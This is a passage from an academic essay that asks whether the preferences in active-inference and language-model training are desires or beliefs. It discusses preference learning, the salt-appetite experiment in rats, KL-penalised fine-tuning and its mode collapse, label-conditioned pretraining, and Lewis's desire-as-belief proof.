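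Gottwald and Braun also question whether choosing a plan by expected free energy is inference in the usual sense. In variational inference, the agent adjusts its approximation to fit a fixed model. Expected free energy depends on the agent's current forecasts, so the model the agent is fitting changes as the forecasts do. Most implementations avoid the problem by using one free energy for perception and another for action. Gottwald and Braun conclude that the whole process is not a single variational inference, and that the rule for combining preferences with the world model doesn't follow from first principles. Preferences are called beliefs largely in the hope of explaining perception and action by one principle. If a designer has to choose the rule that makes C guide action, inference alone doesn't explain why the agent pursues what C describes.

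### Whether C is a desire or a belief

Junker and colleagues give two reasons for treating C as a desire. The agent ranks plans by how close they come to C, and C is independent of the agent's beliefs about its surroundings. If the agent explores for a long time and only ever sees blue, it will update A until it expects blue everywhere, but C will still assign 0.9 to red. They conclude that the agent is Humean because it can still prefer red after learning that its whole world is blue.

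The four tests support them. Contrary evidence doesn't change C, and the designer can reverse C without altering any forecast. Reversing it changes the agent's chance of leaving the blue room from 72% to 52%. C ranks plans that differ in how likely they are to produce the preferred outcomes. In the standard models, the agent doesn't learn C.

The agent is motivated by information gain as well as by C. If C gave red and blue the same probability, the agent would still leave the room 62% of the time, for the information. The information gain depends only on A and B, so an opponent of the Humean theory could say that here beliefs motivate the agent without a desire. But the agent values information only because the scoring formula includes a term for it, and a designer could halve the weight of that term, or delete it, without changing the world model. A Humean can reasonably call the term a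 desire for information that the designer has written into the formula instead of into C.

Parr, Pezzulo and Friston take the opposite view of C in their textbook *Active Inference* (2022), which Junker and colleagues quote. They say an agent that favours one plan over another has "simply a belief about what it expects to do, and to encounter". They accept that this will seem strange to anyone trained in reinforcement learning, which keeps value and belief apart. The 2015 paper similarly defined preferred outcomes as those an agent expects a priori to bring about through its behaviour.

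Millidge and colleagues support part of this reading. They write that active inference gives up an unbiased world model for one that "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled", and that control as inference keeps its goals and its world model strictly separate. This only appears to contradict Junker and colleagues. The formula for expected free energy contains two distributions over observations, the forecast q(o | plan) and the preferences C(o), and only C has the bias that Millidge and colleagues describe. If the forecast were biased too, the agent would think it likely to see red even if it stayed in the blue room, and would have no reason to leave.

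The red-and-blue agent has three different probabilities for seeing red. C gives it 0.9, and the forecast for leaving gives it 0.2. Since the agent leaves 72% of the time, its overall probability of seeing red next is 0.72 × 0.2, or about 0.14. If C were a belief about what the agent will encounter, the agent would hold contradictory beliefs, giving red a probability of both 0.9 and 0.14.

Parr and his co-authors could answer that C is a prior, which describes what the agent expects before it considers its circumstances. Junker and colleagues consider such a reading, in which C means something like "given the kind of creature I am, these are the things I expect to observe". A belief about what is normal for a kind of creature can survive exceptions. For example, a fish on the deck of a boat isn't evidence against the claim that fish live in water.

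This is the most plausible way to read C as a belief, but it has two problems. First, a prior should lead to the posterior through Bayes' rule, and no evidence takes this agent from 0.9 to 0.14. It calculates the 0.14 from A, B and its probabilities for the two plans, then uses the same C for its next decision. Second, a belief about a kind should respond to evidence about that kind. If the agent learned that creatures like it nearly always see blue, it should lower the 0.9, but nothing in the standard model would make it do so.

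The textbook's description fits the probabilities of the plans better than it fits C. The agent gives leaving a probability of 0.72, which is an accurate belief about its own future behaviour. It derives this belief partly from its preferences, as a person might predict that they will have coffee because they know they like it. A Humean can accept that such predictions exist, and even that they guide movement, because the agent still needs C to form them.

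Junker and colleagues' case would be weaker if the agent learned C from the same observations and by the same rule as A and B.

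## Learning preferences from experience

Designers usually fix an active inference agent's preferences in advance, but people's and animals' preferences change over time. Klein (2021) argues in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* that a theory containing only predictions can't explain how these preferences change.

### Klein's dilemma

The agent in Klein's example acts on the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water", and then learns that the water is contaminated. As Junker and colleagues present it, the argument has four steps:

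1. The prediction drives action only if the agent can't remove the error by revising the prediction.
2. When the agent learns that the water is contaminated, it ought to revise the prediction.
3. Predictive processing has one rule for revising predictions, which is Bayesian updating.
4. If that rule can change the prediction when the water is contaminated, it can also change it when the agent has merely gone a long time without water.

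Suppose the agent keeps a tally of what it did when it was thirsty. It drank on nine of ten occasions, so it predicts drinking with probability 0.9. Ten more thirsty occasions in a desert, with nothing to drink, would lower this to 0.45, just when the agent most needs to look for water. If the tally were 9,000 to 1,000, the same ten occasions would lower the probability only to 0.899. But the agent would then have to refuse contaminated water 10,000 times before the probability fell to 0.45.

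One reply is to add a condition, as in "unless the water is contaminated, when I am thirsty, I drink water". The agent can hold this prediction with any degree of confidence, because learning that the water is contaminated doesn't contradict it. This works for every danger the agent has listed, but Klein objects that the list would be practically endless, and that the agent would need it before meeting the dangers. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a drink already make over a million combinations. The agent could avoid storing them all by working out what each drink would do to it, but it would then need to know which effects to avoid, which means ranking outcomes.

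A better reply is to make the firm prediction about the body. The agent always predicts that it will be hydrated and well, and it has a separate, revisable forecast of what tap water will do. When it learns that the water is contaminated, it changes only the forecast and looks for another drink to fulfil the firm prediction. This handles Klein's example, but it separates the predictions that drive action from those that evidence can revise, much as a Humean separates desires from beliefs. The firm predictions also need relative weights, because somebody close to dying of thirst might reasonably drink the contaminated water.

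Klein's opponents face harder examples than this one. A Humean could say that the agent's basic desires stayed the same, because it never wanted to be ill and it learned that tap water would make it ill. A theory of value learning also has to explain how an outcome can become better or worse in itself, as when somebody stops liking the taste of coffee.

### Counting outcomes

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Active Inference: Demystified and Compared*, let an agent learn its preferences with the rule it uses to learn about the world. For each outcome, the agent keeps a count, which starts at one and rises by one whenever the outcome occurs. The preference for an outcome is its share of the total. (The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, the standard Bayesian tool for learning probabilities of this kind.)

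Suppose an agent has reached a goal twice and hit an obstacle eight times. Its preferences are

Goal: (1 + 2) / (2 + 10) = 0.25

Obstacle: (1 + 8) / (2 + 10) = 0.75

Suppose one path certainly leads to the goal and another to the obstacle, and the agent has nothing to learn from either. The expected free energy is −log 0.25 = 1.39 for the path to the goal and −log 0.75 = 0.29 for the path to the obstacle, so the agent takes the path to the obstacle 75% of the time. If a designer multiplies the expected free energies by a precision of 5, the agent takes that path 99.6% of the time.

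The agent's choices then affect its later counts. An agent that chooses in exact proportion to its counts could end up with almost any preference. If it starts with one count for each outcome, every long-run share of obstacles between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With higher precision, the agent eventually settles on one outcome, usually the one that got ahead early.

Sajid and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake of nine squares, one of which had a Frisbee and another a hole. The agent could not leave either of these squares once it had reached it. When the researchers set the preferences by hand, making the Frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole, the agent reached the Frisbee in nearly every episode. When they gave it flat preferences that it couldn't change, it reached the Frisbee about half the time. They then switched on different kinds of learning:

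- In 15 runs, the agent learned only about the lake. It explored efficiently, without returning to squares it had already visited in the first episode, and kept trying new routes afterwards.
- In 10 runs for each of two kinds of outcome, it learned only its preferences. Agents that kept falling into the hole came to seek it, while agents that kept finding the Frisbee came to seek that.
- In another 10 runs, it learned both. It explored at first, but after five episodes it went straight to the hole.

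Sajid and colleagues describe the agent as observing its own behaviour and concluding, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". They accept that this would be undesirable if the designer wanted it to fetch the Frisbee. But in their view, active inference doesn't require an agent to maximise reward. They count an agent as successful if it learns and maintains a consistent way of behaving, so that it can "maintain a coherent phenotype and persist over time".

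The hole-seeking agent meets this standard only because the simulated hole does it no harm. An animal that learned to prefer whatever happened to it most often might come to prefer injury or hunger, and it wouldn't persist long. The rule is more believable as a model of habit, such as a commuter's attachment to a familiar route, than as a model of how an animal learns what is good for it.

### The restaurant and the second dilemma

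Junker and colleagues illustrate their objection with an agent that spends a long time in an Italian village with one restaurant. It doesn't know what it likes, so it orders at random and keeps a tally of what it eats. By chance, it has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else. It begins to favour spaghetti, which adds to the tally, and eventually it concludes that it enjoys spaghetti and eats it for the rest of its life.

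The agent's tally doesn't include how the food tasted. People can tell from one bite that a dish is bad, might tire of spaghetti after a month, and don't need repeated exposure to learn to dislike pain. Junker and colleagues conclude that active inference faces a dilemma. If agents learn preferences the way they learn beliefs, their preferences and expectations should converge, which makes it hard to explain how somebody can like one thing and expect another. If agents learn preferences by a separate rule, the theory contains desires after all.

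The convergence is only partial. The agent's world model predicts what will follow each action, whereas its tally records how often each outcome has occurred overall. An agent that prefers obstacles can still know which path leads to the goal. The hole-seeking and Frisbee-seeking agents had the same model of the lake, because Sajid and colleagues had switched off learning of the world model. Learned preferences can therefore vary while the world model stays fixed, and they rank actions, as desires do.

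But learned preferences also change with contrary evidence. Suppose the agent that prefers red with probability 0.9 learned this from eight sightings of red and none of blue. If it moves to a place where everything is blue, its preference for red falls to 0.5 after eight blue observations and to 0.1 after eighty blue observations in total. An agent with a fixed preference would still want red, but the counting agent stops wanting it because it no longer sees any. By this test and by its learning rule, the counting agent's preference is a belief about what usually happens to it.

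An agent can avoid the spaghetti problem without giving up Bayesian learning. Da Costa and colleagues describe a common approach in which the designer gives certain rewarding observations a fixed high preference, and the agent counts which states produce them. In the restaurant, the agent would prefer a pleasant taste from the start and learn which dishes provide one. If it began with one count each for "pleasant" and "unpleasant", a single good plate of fish would raise its estimated probability that fish tastes pleasant from 0.5 to 0.67, however often it had eaten spaghetti. The agent learns only about the world, not what to prefer. This is a good account of how people discover what they like, and a Humean can accept all of it.

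### Learning from an expert

An agent can also count somebody else's outcomes. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, trained a neural network on recordings of an expert performing a task. Given the current observation, the network predicts what the expert will observe next. The agent then uses this prediction as its preference distribution, so it gets a higher reward for reaching situations that the expert would probably have reached:

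reward = log p(next observation | current observation) + information gain

An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then maximise the total.

Learned preferences help when reaching a goal requires first moving away from it, as in the mountain-car problem. A preference centred on the goal penalises reversing, whereas the network gives reversing a high probability because the expert reversed too. Shin and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations for each of three simple control tasks and averaged their results over 50 runs. They report that learned preferences worked better than hand-set ones, especially in the mountain-car task, where the hand-set version learned little. The information-gain term made no significant difference overall.

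Shin and colleagues also compared their method with two older ways of learning from an expert. It did better than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the expert's behaviour, on both tasks where they could compare the two. Directly copying the expert's actions worked about as well as their method on the mountain car task and better at balancing a pole on a cart. They acknowledge that they tested only fairly simple environments and that learning was unstable.

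With their method, Bayesian learning need not make an agent's preferences converge with its world model, because the agent learns the two by similar rules but from different data. Suppose an expert reached the goal eight times and hit the obstacle twice. An agent that counted these outcomes would give the goal a preference of 0.75. It would keep that preference even if it then hit the obstacle eighty times itself, because its own failures are not evidence about the expert.

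The network was trained only to predict what the expert will see, which a supporter of the view that desires are expectations could find encouraging. However, the prediction acts as a goal only because the agent uses it to decide what to bring about. A spectator could use the same network just to forecast what the expert will see. The method also takes the expert's goal as given. Shin and colleagues took their experts from a public collection of reinforcement-learning agents, which had learned from rewards that somebody else had designed.

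Later work has not settled where an agent's preferences should come from. Torresan and colleagues, writing in 2025, say that researchers have given the question "hardly any attention". *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (2026) cites both Sajid and colleagues and Shin and colleagues, and addresses robots that have only a few demonstrations to learn from. The approaches differ in what fixes the goal:

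| Source of the preferences | What the agent learns | What fixes the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, as in Torresan and colleagues' experiment | Only how the world works | The designer |
| Fixed preference for reward, as Da Costa and colleagues describe | Which states bring reward | Whoever decides what counts as reward |
| The agent's own outcomes, as in Sajid and colleagues' simulations | What usually happens to it | The environment and early luck |
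| An expert's outcomes, as in Shin and colleagues' method | What the expert usually sees | The expert's goal and the designer's choice of expert |

### The salt experiment

An experiment on rats shows that an outcome can change in value without any new evidence about what leads to it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers, each of which came out of the wall with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted a sugar solution into the rat's mouth. After another, it squirted a 9% sodium chloride solution, about three times as salty as seawater. The third lever predicted nothing. The rats' behavior had no effect on the squirts.

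The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings of levers and squirts, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the effects of severe salt deficiency, a state they had never experienced.

The next day, Robinson and Berridge showed the rats the levers without any squirts. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then grasped, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the third lever didn't change. They didn't taste the salt solution again until later that day, when they showed 40 times as many signs of enjoyment as on any earlier day. After several days of recovery, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever,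 although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

Before the first test, the rats had learned nothing new about the lever or the taste of salt. They had only bad experiences of the salt solution, so a method that predicts value from past experience would have kept them away. Sajid and colleagues' rule, which counts outcomes, doesn't explain the change either. If a rat had received 50 squirts of each solution, the rule would give salt and sugar equal preferences both before and after the injection.

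In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) suggest that the rats had stored the lever's link to the taste of salt separately from how good that taste was, and that when the lever reappeared, the brain recalculated its value from the current state of the body. They note that ordinary planning would have trouble doing this from memory, because the rats had no memory of salt tasting pleasant.

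Robinson and Berridge use a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out later rewards, it is

motivational value = learned value + log κ

where κ depends on the state of the body. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. If that value is −2, the cue becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 7.4. The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain why the injection raised κ for salt and not for sugar.

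A defender of active inference can explain this by including the body in the model. Suppose the rat's sodium can be low, normal or high, and its fixed preferences for these are 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. It believes that salt raises its sodium by one level. If it knows its current level and has nothing to learn, its choices are as follows:

| Current sodium | Result of taking salt | Result of avoiding salt | Chance of taking salt |
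|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | High | Normal | 5% |
| Low | Normal | Low | 95% |

The injection reverses the rat's behaviour by giving it new evidence about its own body, without changing its preferences or its beliefs about what salt does. The same reply, based on predictions about the body, worked for the contaminated water, and other frameworks can make it too. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives a reinforcement-learning agent a drive that tracks how far the body is from balance. In *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, the utility of salt also depends on the animal's physiological state.

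The model needs two additions to fit the rats' behavior. The rats had never had a salt deficiency, so they couldn't have learned from experience that salt would relieve one. That belief would have to be innate, or to follow from something they had learned in their normal state. The model also needs to explain why the rats nibbled a metal lever, because it describes only a choice between taking and avoiding salt. The lever wasn't salty, and pressing it had never produced salt, so an agent that planned by forecasting the results of its actions would have had no reason to touch it.

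When rats do have to plan, they often fail to make this kind of adjustment. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which newly salt-deprived rats didn't repeat actions that had earned them salt until they had tasted it again while deprived. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar result, in which thirsty rats worked harder for sugar-water than for food pellets only if they had been thirsty during pretraining. A defender of active inference could say that these rats had to learn that sugar-water relieves thirst, which is a belief about the world. That would explain the thirsty rats, but if rats have an innate belief that salt relieves a deficiency, it is unclear why they need to taste salt before they will work for it.

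The explanation based on bodily states also requires the preference for normal sodium to stay fixed. Suppose the rat had learned preferences of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 for low, normal and high sodium from 100 counts, and kept counting during a long deficiency. After 85 observations of low sodium, it would prefer low and normal levels equally. With more such observations, it would start avoiding the salt it needed.

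## Rewards and conditions in language model training

A language model is a neural network pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of documents. It can then write by drawing tokens from its predictions. It also imitates insults and wrong answers from these documents, so engineers train it further towards what people want. Several of their methods encode that goal in the same ways as control as inference and return-conditioned policies.

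### A reward treated as evidence

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network learns to predict which of two texts people will prefer, and its score for a text x becomes the reward r(x). Engineers then adjust the language model's distribution over texts, q, to maximise

J(q) = E[r(x)] − b × KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ is the pretrained model, E averages over texts drawn from q, and b sets the price of departing from p₀. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best q is

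p*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x) / b) / Z

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood. As in control as inference, the imaginary evidence is that the text is optimal, and b is the temperature. The prior is now a model of what people write, whereas the coffee drinker's prior was to act at random.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that also covers an agent's whole trajectory. Rearranging the formula for p* gives r(x) = b × log(p*(x) / p₀(x)) + b × log Z, and substituting this into J gives

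J(q) = b × log Z − b × KL(q ‖ p*)

Z doesn't depend on q, so J is highest when the divergence is zero and q equals p*.

Suppose the pretrained model answers a rude customer with an insult 90% of the time and an apology 10% of the time. The insult has a reward of 0, the apology has a reward of 1, and b is 0.25. The weights are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the insult and 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46 for the apology, so the trained model should apologise with probability 5.46 / 6.36, or about 0.86. This gives a J of 0.46, compared with 0.10 for the pretrained model and 0.42 for a model that always apologises.

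The update teaches the model nothing about how people write, although it looks like learning. If 90% of real replies to rude customers are insults, the pretrained model predicts those replies well, and the update makes it predict them badly. The model's probabilities match its own future behaviour equally well before and after the update, so this match can't explain the change from insults to apologies, though it might appeal to someone who thinks that wants are expectations about what one will do.

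Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models with a KL penalty. Maximising reward without the penalty ruins the model, and some methods that minimise a different divergence work well even though they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They infer that the method succeeds because it matches a target distribution. That may be right about the algorithm, but somebody still has to build the target from a reward or a rule such as "never curse". Without either, the target is the pretrained model itself, so training would not remove its offensive language.

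### What is lost as the penalty shrinks

Lowering b raises the probability of an apology from 23% at b = 1 to 86% at 0.25 and 99.96% at 0.1. As b approaches 0, the prior only determines how probability is divided among the texts with the highest reward. Suppose there are two possible apologies, a common one with a prior of 0.08 and a rarer one with a prior of 0.02, and both have a reward of 1. The ratio of their probabilities is 4 to 1 for every positive b, so they approach 80% and 20%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this limit the filtered model, because it is the pretrained model conditioned on success.

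At b = 0, the objective no longer fixes that ratio, so a model that always repeats one apology gets the same expected reward as one that varies its wording. The prior also stops protecting the model from errors in the reward. If the reward network mistakenly gives the rarer apology a reward of 1.1, the common one is still 2.7 times as probable at b = 0.25, but at b = 0.01 the rarer one is over 5,000 times as probable. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that even a perfect reward wouldn't prevent collapse onto a single answer, and that a model with a full distribution over answers can also indicate how uncertain it is.

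Training can destroy variety well before b reaches zero. Dymetman shows this with a tiny model that writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and succeeds if the first and last match. Its choice of the last digit can depend only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. At b = 0.2 it gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, while the filtered model gives about 49% to the other six valid sequences. At b = 0.1 it gave 97% to 000 alone. Dymetman expects a similar loss of variety in large language models, because memorising one good answer is easier than keeping all of them in proportion, but offers this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

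Results from large models fit the prediction. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that training on automatically checked answers often raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds but lowers the chance that at least one of many does. Models often also lose earlier skills. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the objective itself causes mode collapse, whichever algorithm optimises it. The two apologies illustrate one way this can happen, since no value of b makes them equally common. GX-Chen and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the target covers all the good outputs, which made the language models' outputs more diverse.

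A stronger penalty also preserves variety, but *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that it lowers accuracy in training and can limit how much a weak model improves. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) therefore penalises only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers. On mathematics tests, this worked better than an ordinary penalty of similar strength.

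### Fine-tuning on successful outputs

Engineers can also train directly toward the filtered model. They draw many answers from a model, keep those that pass a test, and train the model to predict those answers. This is success conditioning with the original model as the behaviour policy. Russo lists the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 among the systems whose developers used this method.

Fine-tuning a model on its successful answers is closely related to reinforcement learning. Russo shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, the first step of this fine-tuning changes the network in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The two methods differ after that step, because REINFORCE collects new answers after every step, while fine-tuning takes many steps on the old ones.

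Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out that imitating successes and reinforcement learning with a penalty also minimise the KL divergence in different directions. Imitation minimises KL(p* ‖ q), which is large if the model neglects any correct answer. Reinforcement learning with a penalty minimises KL(q ‖ p*), which mainly penalises wrong answers and penalises missing correct ones less. They built a method with a setting that moves between the two and tested it on writing mathematical proofs. Settings near imitation proved the most theorems when the model had 256 attempts at each, while settings near reinforcement learning did best with one attempt.

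Text generation avoids most of the environmental luck that caused errors in return-conditioned policies. The state is the text so far, and adding a given token always produces the same new text, so a model that reproduces a successful answer also succeeds. Russo uses this to show that if the trained model's prediction loss over a whole successful answer exceeds that of the exact success-conditioned policy by Δ, their success rates differ by at most √(Δ/2), which is 10 percentage points if Δ is 0.02. Luck matters again when a model searches the web or talks to a customer, because it doesn't control the results or replies.

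A correct answer can be a bad training example if the method behind it is faulty. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is right, but the same trick turns 16/68 into 1/8, which is wrong. Suppose a model uses a sound method half the time and gets 90% of those answers right, and uses a faulty method the other half and gets 10% right. If only attempts with correct final answers are kept, 100 attempts yield 45 sound examples and 5 faulty ones, so a tenth of the training data demonstrates the faulty method. Kruszewski and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by using Lean, a proof assistant that verifies the whole proof.

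*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) shows how a KL penalty can encourage a mismatch between reasoning and answer in models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. The penalty adds up over tokens, so it is much smaller for changing a short final answer than for changing the long reasoning before it. Training therefore tends to change the answer but not the reasoning.

### Training on quality labels

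Engineers can label bad text instead of discarding it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer to mark each sentence or line of code as good or bad. They trained a network to predict the text together with its labels, then gave it the "good" label to generate new text. They compare this method with the Decision Transformer. If a network learns the labelled text perfectly, it follows the formula for a return-conditioned policy, with the label in place of the return and an ordinary pretrained model in place of the behaviour policy.

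The networks were small even for the time, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training text. Training with labels reduced the average toxicity score of their output to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining. Filtering out the bad documents was also effective, but on two of the three tasks it damaged general abilities more than any other method. Introducing the labels halfway through training worked less well. Networks trained that way scored 0.0018 on a measure of leaked personal information, compared with 0.0013 for networks that had labels throughout. Networks trained with labels were still vulnerable to attack, and their output kept getting worse as an automated attacker refined its prompts.

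Later work with larger networks supports adding labels early in training. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues inserted a warning tag into harmful passages while pretraining a network with 1.7 billion parameters. When the network writes, a search program repeatedly discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to be followed by the tag. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, attempts to elicit harmful text succeeded about 8% of the time if the tags were present in pretraining, and about 30% if they were added only during fine-tuning.

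The best time to introduce tags and other safety data depends on how the network will be used. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that the search program worked best when these data were included from the start. With ordinary sampling, the safest networks were often those trained only on safe text for the first 20% to 60% of training.

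The label can also describe something other than quality, such as a text's source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reduced toxicity by giving the model Wikipedia's web address before it wrote. This helped even a model with standard pretraining, but it helped more when the model had trained with such metadata. A web address records only where a text came from, so a user who prompts with one has to know which sources are good.

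*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the labels with written comments. Another model commented on each answer, and a network with 7 billion parameters learned to predict the answer from the question and the comment. Users then supply the comment they want the answer to deserve. On a set of mathematics problems, the network scored 68.5% with praise as the comment and 17.1% with a comment such as "incoherent and incomplete". It had scored 63.8% before this training.

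Luo and colleagues then had the network answer further questions with praise as the request, collected new comments on those answers, and trained the network on the results. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 28.8% to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% from a standard reinforcement-learning method. Requesting concise answers caused a problem, however, because those answers earned comments praising their concision, and training on these comments made the next answers shorter still.

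### Where the goal ends up

Luo and colleagues also prove that conditioning on praise gives the optimum of the KL-penalised objective when b is 1 and the reward is log P(praise | x), so labels and rewards can define the same target. An engineer could reproduce the filtered model without any training by discarding the pretrained model's insults until an apology appears, which would take ten attempts on average. If training worked perfectly, customers would see the same replies from all of these systems, but the goal would be in a different place in each.

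Labels make the goal an input that the user can replace, as the fall from 68.5% to 17.1% shows, whereas discarding insults leaves the goal in the engineer's separate program. Luo and colleagues gave the same comments to a version of the network that its makers had already trained to follow instructions, and it scored 76.2% with praise and 77.4% with criticism. They attribute this to training only on good answers. The network had learned to answer well and still did so when given criticism, but it had also never been trained on comments of this kind.

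In training with rewards or on successes, the goal becomes part of the weights, the numbers that determine the network's output. Nobody could recover it from the output alone. A model that apologises 86% of the time might have had a prior of 10% and a reward of 1, or a prior of 50% and a reward of 0.45. If the engineer has kept the pretrained model and knows b, comparing the two models does recover the difference in reward:

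0.25 × [ log(0.86 / 0.1) − log(0.14 / 0.9) ] ≈ 1

So the prior and the reward can be separated in the formula and in a pair of networks, but the trained network doesn't have to contain either as a distinct part.

Some evidence suggests that the two stay partly distinct inside the network. Maini and colleagues took a network with ordinary pretraining, fine-tuned it on examples that included refusals of harmful requests, and then trained it on mathematics. The success rate of attacks nearly quadrupled, although the mathematics had nothing to do with safety. The old tendencies had apparently survived the first round of fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues found that when safety training had begun earlier, a simple linear classifier could use the network's internal activity to tell safe text from harmful text more accurately. The network therefore represents the distinction, but it could do so equally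 well and still write harmful text.

*The Choice of Divergence* reports that models lose earlier skills, which suggests that the formula's separation between goal and world model can fail in a network. In the formula, a reward can't change the relative probability of two texts that earn the same reward, so training a model to solve equations shouldn't affect its French if good and bad French both earn nothing. But a network uses the same weights for both tasks, so changing the reward can also change what the model has learned about French.

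Labels don't guarantee a clean separation either. Luo and colleagues' second stage trains the network on answers to its own favourable requests, so some of the goal can pass into the weights, as the shrinking answers suggest. A written comment can also be both a claim and a request. "The second step is wrong" should be ignored if the second step is right, but *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on feedback may follow mistaken criticism indiscriminately.

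The learning rule is the best support for the view that goals can be expectations. A model that trains on successful answers learns to apologise by predicting the next token, just as it learned grammar. Judged by how it was learned, its tendency to apologise is a belief about what its training texts contain. But those texts misrepresent how people write because the engineer removed the insults, much as the mountain car's designers manipulated its training environment. In both cases the learner only had to predict, because someone else had chosen what it would see according to a preference.

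## Lewis's proof against desire as belief

If an agent's desire were a belief, the belief would have to keep matching the desire as the agent learned more. In 1988, David Lewis proved that a rational agent's desire can't keep matching the most obvious candidate, the belief that the desired thing would be good. His proof concerns beliefs about value, not predictions, but we can adapt it to test the view that wanting something is expecting it.

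### The thesis

Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in 1999) opens with a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is an affable old friend, while Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. An opponent of the Humean theory concludes that a belief moved you against your desires. Lewis answers that you did want to hire the best candidate, but that this desire was "cold", meaning that you felt no enthusiasm about it. The opponent can reply that this cold desire is just the belief that hiring Meane would be good.

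Lewis turned that reply into an equation, which he called Desire as Belief:

V(A) = P(A is good)

V(A) is the desirability of A on a scale from 0 to 1, and the equation is supposed to hold for every rational agent and every proposition A. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that a Humean could accept it. Smith, who defends the Humean theory, allows that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs, which doesn't make them the same state. If the equation is false, though, a degree of desire can't simply be a degree of belief that something is good.

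### The proof

Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of A is how good the agent expects things to be if A is true:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w)

The sum runs over every complete way w that the world could be, and u(w) is how much the agent values it. The simplest version of the proof, from 1996, has four steps:

1. Learning A leaves V(A) unchanged, because V(A) already uses the probabilities given A. This premise is known as invariance.
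2. The thesis has to hold both before and after the agent learns A. Before, V(A) = P(A is good). Afterwards, V(A) = P(A is good | A).
3. Therefore P(A is good | A) = P(A is good), so the belief that A is good must be independent of A.
4. Ordinary learning can destroy this independence.

To see how, let A be the proposition that an office will buy a new coffee machine. An employee doesn't know whether it will, or whether that would be good, and considers the four combinations equally likely. The office manager knows both answers and has promised to email the staff if and only if the office won't buy the machine and buying it wouldn't be good. No email arrives, so the employee learns that A is true, A is good, or both.

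| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The office buys it, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The office buys it, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The office doesn't buy it, but that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The office doesn't buy it, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the deadline, the probability that the purchase is good was 1/2, whether or not the employee assumed that the office would buy the machine. Now it is 2/3 overall but still 1/2 given the purchase. The thesis therefore implies that the employee desires the purchase to degree 2/3, but would desire it only to degree 1/2 after learning that it will happen. By step 1, learning this can't change how much the employee desires the purchase.

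Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate the proof with the opposite evidence, that A and "A is good" are not both true. In the example, this would lower the probability that the purchase is good to 1/3, and the probability that it is good given the purchase to 0. Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that it doesn't help to say that desire is only proportional or nearly equal to belief in goodness, because different evidence can make either probability much larger than the other.

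The evidence in the table would pose no problem for the thesis if the employee had already ruled out the fourth case. Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, use this to derive what they call the Pessimistic Conclusion, that if the thesis held for every reasonable state of mind, anything that wasn't good would have to be true.

### What the replies give up

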